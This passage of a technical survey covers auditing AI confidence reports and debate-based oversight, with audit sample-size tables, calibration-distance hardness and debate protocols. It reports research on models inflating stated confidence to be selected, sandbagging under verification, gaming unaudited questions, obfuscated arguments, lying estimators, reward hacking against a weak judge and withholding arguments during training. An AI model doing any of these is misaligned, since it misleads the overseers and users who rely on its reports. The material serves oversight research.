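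Zhou and colleagues tested this on language models that competed to have their contributions selected. With selection as the only reward, the models raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points, and 96% of those that could gain from it crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed. In another experiment, where the models had a tool that calculated payoffs, subtracting the value of selection from the reward cut crossings from 75% to 2%. This works only if someone knows what selection is worth, which is plausible inside a single software system but less so for a company whose product sells better when it sounds certain.

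### How many audits a claim needs

Suppose a user wants to know how often a system is right when it reports 90%. If the auditor draws $n$ of those answers independently at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the audited accuracy is off by 0.05 or more to

$$2e^{-2n(0.05)^2}.$$

This falls to 5% at about 740 audits, whatever the true accuracy is. A less cautious calculation, which assumes the accuracy is near 90%, gives about 140. At \$2,000 per check, the price in the earlier example, 740 audits cost about \$1.5 million and cover a single confidence level. Ten levels require 7,400 audits. If an auditor checks 5% of answers, the system must produce 148,000 answers to reach that number.

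A system that has passed every audit may still have a higher error rate than its record suggests. If its error rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ audits find no error is $(1-e)^n$. This drops to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$, so 300 clean audits are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%. QED's 17 accepted proofs are consistent with an error rate of up to 16%, even if they were all independent.

The number of audits needed also depends on the claim. A single error refutes the claim that a system is never wrong, but not the claim that it is right 90% of the time, since such a system should make some errors. The table gives the number of random audits needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, using a test that rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time.

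| Claim | Actual record | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | Wrong 5% of the time | 59 |
| Never wrong | Wrong 1% of the time | 299 |
| Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time | 13 |
| Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time | About 130 |
| Right 90% of the time | Right 85% of the time | About 470 |

A few checks are therefore enough to detect gross overconfidence, even on research problems. Confirming fine calibration takes hundreds of checks. To confirm that a system is never wrong, one must either check every answer or argue from the method, for example that a program such as Lean accepts only valid proofs.

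### The distance to calibration

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, can be misleading even when an auditor knows every answer. If a forecaster gives a 49% chance of "yes" to a question whose answer is "yes", and a 51% chance to an equally common question whose answer is "no", the expected calibration error is 0.51, because each forecast differs from its outcome by that much. But changing both forecasts to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated. The *calibration distance*, which is the smallest average change that achieves perfect calibration, is therefore 0.01.

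Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that calculating this distance exactly can be NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. Every perfectly calibrated forecast comes from sorting the questions into groups and giving each question the fraction of "yes" answers in its group. There are 115,975 ways to sort 10 questions and about $5 \times 10^{13}$ ways to sort 20. If all the questions have equal weight and fixed answers, Qiao's algorithm finds the best grouping in about $n^4$ steps for $n$ questions. The problem becomes NP-hard if the weights are unequal or the answers are partly random. Mathematical questions have fixed answers, but correcting for report-dependent audits makes the weights unequal, so an efficient exact calculation is no longer guaranteed.

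Confirming that a forecaster is close to calibrated is easier than confirming that it is far from calibrated. A suitable grouping proves that the distance is small, and anyone can check it quickly. Confirming that the distance is large requires showing that every grouping is far away, and nobody knows a short way to prove that in general.

In practice, an auditor is more likely to run out of checked answers than computing time. Qiao also gives an approximation method that takes polynomial time for any fixed tolerance, and related measures such as the *smooth calibration error* are easy to calculate. But estimating the distance itself to within ε from random samples requires at least $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$ checked answers, up to a constant factor, where $N$ is the number of possible questions. For a million questions and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 20,000.

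### Scoring what a system declines to answer

An abstention cannot be wrong, so a system can pass any audit for errors by never answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) scored 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models had little or no basis for answering, such as questions about invented people or about events after their training. Two of the three scores are the share of responses that abstain or hedge and the share that avoid a plain falsehood, so a system that always abstained would get full marks on both.

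The third score measures calibration on the answers a model does give. More cautious models were not always better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% of the questions, the second-lowest share, but had the second-best calibration. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged the most, on 86% of them, and had middling calibration.

Calibration tests should exclude any confidence that a model states after abstaining. Şenol and colleagues instructed models to report 0 when they abstained, but the models did so in 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some often reported 95% or more, perhaps to express confidence in the decision to abstain.

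A fair test has to reward answering as well as abstaining. AbstentionBench, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses, pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so a system that abstains indiscriminately scores badly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems at the same coverage, which is the share of questions they answer. If a system would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong by answering them all, and it abstains on 200, its error rate on the rest depends on which 200 it chooses. If 150 of the withheld answers would have been wrong, 150 errors remain among 800 answers, or 19%. If it chooses at random, about 240 errors remain, or 30%. Training can also change the answers a system still gives, so the comparison counts those changes separately.

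*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) measures how many right answers are lost when a model abstains. A model trained with a penalty of one point per error abstained on 154 mathematics problems. A version trained without the penalty got 33.6% of those problems right and 65.1% wrong, compared with 88.5% right on the whole set. The first model therefore abstained mostly on problems that the second got wrong, which saved about 0.32 points per problem at that penalty. But a user who could easily check answers would have lost about 52 right ones.

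Auditors can examine abstentions in the same way if the system records its best answer and a probability each time it abstains. Random audits can then include the withheld answers.

### Answers with no chance of an audit

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions. An auditor can check any of 8,000 of the answers, but each of the other 2,000 would take a specialist months to check. If the system is right about 95% of the 8,000, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, because the audits give no information about the other 2,000. Neither weighting nor multicalibration can make up for the missing checks, since both need at least some checked answers to questions of that kind. The hard–easy effect suggests that the system's confidence will be least reliable on these questions.

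The auditor can instead give each hard-to-check answer a small chance of a full check. At 1%, the auditor would check about 20 of the 2,000 answers, enough to expose gross overconfidence. But even if all 20 were correct, the error rate could still be up to 14%.

The same gap appears if a system can tell which answers an auditor will check. It can then be well calibrated on those answers and report any confidence on the rest, and the audit will not detect the problem. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training on checked answers never directly corrects the system's confidence on the kinds of question that no one checks. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) raises the related worry that agents might deliberately perform worse while someone is verifying them.

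Zhou and colleagues' scheme draws the audits at random only after the system has submitted its report, so the system cannot predict the result of the draw. But the question itself can still contain clues about whether its answer will be checked. If auditors never check research-level problems, a system that can recognise such problems can predict that its answers to them will go unchecked.

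## Debate as a way to check expensive answers

When a full check takes too much work, AI systems can supply evidence that makes a smaller check possible. Instance checkers get such evidence for some mathematical problems by querying the solver. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant for any argument whose individual steps a person can judge. One AI system defends an answer by splitting its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent picks a claim that looks wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until a human can settle the dispute.

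*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The opponent objects to one function, then to one step in it, and finally to the version of a library that the step uses, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debaters with unlimited computing power could convince a fast judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Real debaters have limited computing power, so an opponent may be unable to find the false claim.

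### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated* argument, meaning one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that the number is composite, but not what its factors are. To find the false claim reliably in every round, the opponent would have to factor the number. A random guess has a 1% chance of being right, and the chance of guessing right in three rounds of splitting is one in a million.

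A long honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. To build such an argument, a debater repeatedly adds a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually some claims are almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

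Most of an error-prone solver's answers are right, as are most steps in an obfuscated argument, but nothing marks the wrong ones. In an argument, though, one wrong step can ruin the whole, so a high success rate per step is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only where a random search would find an error, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

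### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. The *prover* defends an answer, and its opponent, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities and does not have to find the error. For a claim that the prover says is true, the debate goes as follows.

1. The estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, when this probability is higher.
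2. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws random answers to the subclaims from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
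5. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimate is $p$ and the outcome is $z$ (1 for true and 0 for false), the prover's reward in a round is

$$\text{stake} \times s\,(z-p),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The stakes rise from round to round, so that an estimator caught late in the debate loses more than it gained earlier.

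In the factoring example, the estimator can treat exactly one of the 100 claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, which gives every claim a 99% probability of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges 99% as too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has better information than the estimator about where the error is.

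### Why one fragile step matters

The same estimates can make an honest prover lose. The table shows a debate with one round of splitting. The stakes are 1/16 for the initial reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human's judgment. In every row, the prover says that the claim is true.

| The claim | The estimator's report | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% for the claim and every subclaim | 0.0625 |
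| True, and needs all 100 subclaims | 0% for the claim, 99% for each subclaim | 0.01 |
| True, and needs most of 99 subclaims | 0% for the claim, 49.5% for each subclaim | 0.505 |
| False, with one hidden error in 100 subclaims | 0% for the claim, 99% for each subclaim | 0 |

In the second row, the estimator falsely says that one of the subclaims is wrong. Its probability for the claim is off by 100 percentage points, but its probability for each subclaim is off by only 1 percentage point. The prover can win only 0.01, less than the 0.0625 it would have received from an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by lying. The estimator gives the same report in the last row, where it is correct.

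Independent evidence changes this. In the third row, all 99 subclaims are true, and the claim would still hold if up to 49 of them were false. To deny the claim consistently, the estimator has to say that at least 50 subclaims are false. Even if it spreads the doubt evenly, each estimate is off by about 50 points, and the prover wins 0.505. The estimator could instead deny the claim and tell the truth about the subclaims, but it would lose 0.25 for the inconsistency.

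An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the claim by at most ρε. The argument that needs all 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, and the one that needs most of 99 has a ρ of 99/50, or about 2. The stakes in the table suit a ρ of up to 4. A single fragile step in a longer debate can make lying profitable, because it shrinks the estimator's visible error by a factor of 100 while the stakes rise only fourfold.

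### The guarantee and its cost

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of rounds of splitting, and let $V$ be the prover's total reward.

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and its argument is ρ-stable at each step, it has a strategy that earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of the prover, and every η > 0, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

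$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Soundness does not depend on stability, so fragile arguments make the protocol less useful but do not cause it to reward false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use soundness and completeness to derive a result about training. Completeness requires a knowledgeable prover and a stable argument. Suppose each requirement fails on at most 1% of questions. If training gets close enough to an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover is wrong on less than 5% of questions.

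The estimator in the proof is a circuit that can call the prover at every gate. For questions of $n$ bits, its size is at most about

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Its estimates satisfy a form of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests are small circuits that can use the prover's own abilities. The bound on size grows only in proportion to $n$, but the other factors can be enormous. With ten subclaims per step, five rounds and a ρ of 4, η must be below 1/4096 to be smaller than the honest prover's reward. The bound is then about $4 \times 10^{18}$ gates for each bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor.

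The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its repeated corrections, like those in Dwork and colleagues' construction, need the true answers, which would take exponential time to find. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, raises the question of whether other methods could avoid this and suggests that in general they probably could not. In practice, developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds good estimates.

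These guarantees hold on average over a distribution of questions. A high average reward is evidence that the prover is usually right, but the result of a single debate does not guarantee that its answer is correct.

### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later protocol that removes that limitation. The opponent either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. The structure of the argument determines the probabilities for the random choice, so the opponent does not need any idea where the error is.

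Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A paper chosen at random from the 66 therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of exposing the lie. If the prover says only 50 papers support the claim, there may be just one false entry among them, and the chance can fall to 2%.

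In general, the chance is at least $1/\rho$ per round, or $1/\rho^d$ after $d$ rounds. The table shows how many repeated debates are needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim when each of three rounds has the same structure.

| What the prover says | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 2.0 | 22 |
| 66 of 99 support it | 3.9 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 support it | 50 | About 374,000 |
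| The claim needs all 99 subclaims | 99 | About 2.9 million |

A full search would examine 970,299 final claims, so debate saves nothing in the last row. The guarantee now holds for each individual question, and each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use fewer than about $\rho^d$ queries if it treats human judgment as a black box, a source of answers with no known internal structure.

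A second debater may be unnecessary when an argument is robust. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, with incentives that make at least one of them truthful. Their protocols use one untrusted prover, which records every human judgment its answer depends on. Suppose the answer would change only if at least 5% of those judgments were wrong. A false answer then requires at least that share of false entries, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. This resembles a random audit, but the checker examines small judgments within one answer instead of whole answers. Cryptography stops the prover from changing its record after it learns which entries the checker will examine.

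Both approaches work badly for the kind of answer this subject mostly concerns. A mathematical proof normally needs every step to be right, so it is about as fragile as an argument can be. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes argues that the original problem therefore remains. The challenge was to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects all fragile arguments does not do this. Barnes would like a protocol that recognises when the debaters could quickly tell which part of an argument contained an error, as mathematicians often can with a false lemma. Irving agreed. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, handles fragile arguments, but only if the prover writes out every step in full, which gives up most of the saving.

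### Evidence that only looks independent

A prover can make an argument stable by finding several pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote. If each of nine independent pieces has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least five are misleading is about 0.09%. If all nine come from the same dataset and would be misleading together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single piece.

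Asking the human judge more questions cannot establish that evidence is independent, because independence depends on where the evidence came from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the voting method needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful. If the evidence is correlated, the majority can support a false claim, and the debate will then reward the prover for defending it.

Human errors are often correlated too. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asks what happens if people consistently rate pleasant claims as more probable than unpleasant ones. The prover could then steer every debate towards a subclaim on which the judge is biased. Irving replies that such bias could make even a complete examination of the argument give the wrong answer, before debate adds any errors. He mentions safety research as a likely case, because people tend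 to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

The protocol also assumes that the estimator has access to roughly the same skills as the prover. Irving accepts that a much stronger prover could construct arguments the estimator could not resist.

### Provably correct and provably honest

The guarantee of correct answers covers only questions that the prover can answer with a stable argument. UK AISI notes that for problems with no perfect answer "the debate could output anything", and that nobody will know in advance which problems those are. Its open problem "Provably Correct vs Provably Honest" is to find a weaker property that would at least ensure the system gives its best guess.

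UK AISI's first attempt at a definition requires that no small circuit with access to the system's own abilities can do more than slightly better than chance at distinguishing the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. In other words, the system should already be using every low-compute way it has of recognising its own errors. A prover that declares the 600-digit number prime does not meet this definition, because the fast primality test shows that the answer is wrong, even though nobody can find the false step in the argument.

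This would provide something that calibration alone does not. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. Its reports are perfectly calibrated. But suppose a short program, using only the system's own abilities, can pick out 200 doubtful answers, 150 of which are wrong. The system could have reported 25% confidence for those 200 and about 81% for the other 800. Under UK AISI's definition, the uniform 70% is dishonest, because the program flags half of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones.

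As worded, however, the definition would also penalise a system that did report 25% and 81%, because a circuit could use the stated confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. A better version for confidence reports would apply the test only among answers with the same stated confidence. A system would then pass if its reports already contained everything its abilities could reveal about its errors with little computation.

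Even this version would permit a great deal:

- **Frequent errors.** A system that guesses hard-core bits is right half the time and has no efficient way of telling which half, so it passes.
- **Ignorance.** A weaker system has fewer abilities for the circuits to use, which makes the test easier to pass.
- **Miscalibration.** The same guesser could report 99% for every answer. The test looks only for differences between right and wrong answers, so calibration has to be a separate requirement.

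An auditor would also need checked answers to apply the test, and failing to find a successful circuit would not prove that a system is honest. UK AISI hopes that proofs about honesty will need less stability and less computing power than proofs about correctness, but the definition is still a first guess and has no protocol yet.

### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models (1, 3 or 8 billion parameters) for prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. Stronger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% in the main experiment, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

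Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and what training can find, rather than model size, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The debates were shallow, the models were far below the current frontier, and no test included deliberately obfuscated arguments. The results do support the more general objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that theories of debate describe which answers a judge could certify, but should make learning central.

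A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

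| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who cannot check answers would not know when to stop training, so avoiding a later decline matters more to them than two extra points.

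This depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues consider this the probable default result of debate training. A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers far beyond a judge's ability.

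The choice of judge also matters, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. If this difference between humans and weaker models holds generally, it is a serious practical problem, because training requires far more judgments than people can make.

Some evidence supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held. But their arguments for the opposite position were sometimes more elaborate and of higher quality, so a judge who rewards elaborate arguments could favour the wrong side.

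Debate can also fail if a system withholds its best arguments during training, since training cannot reinforce arguments the system never makes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists guarantees against this as a separate requirement, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.
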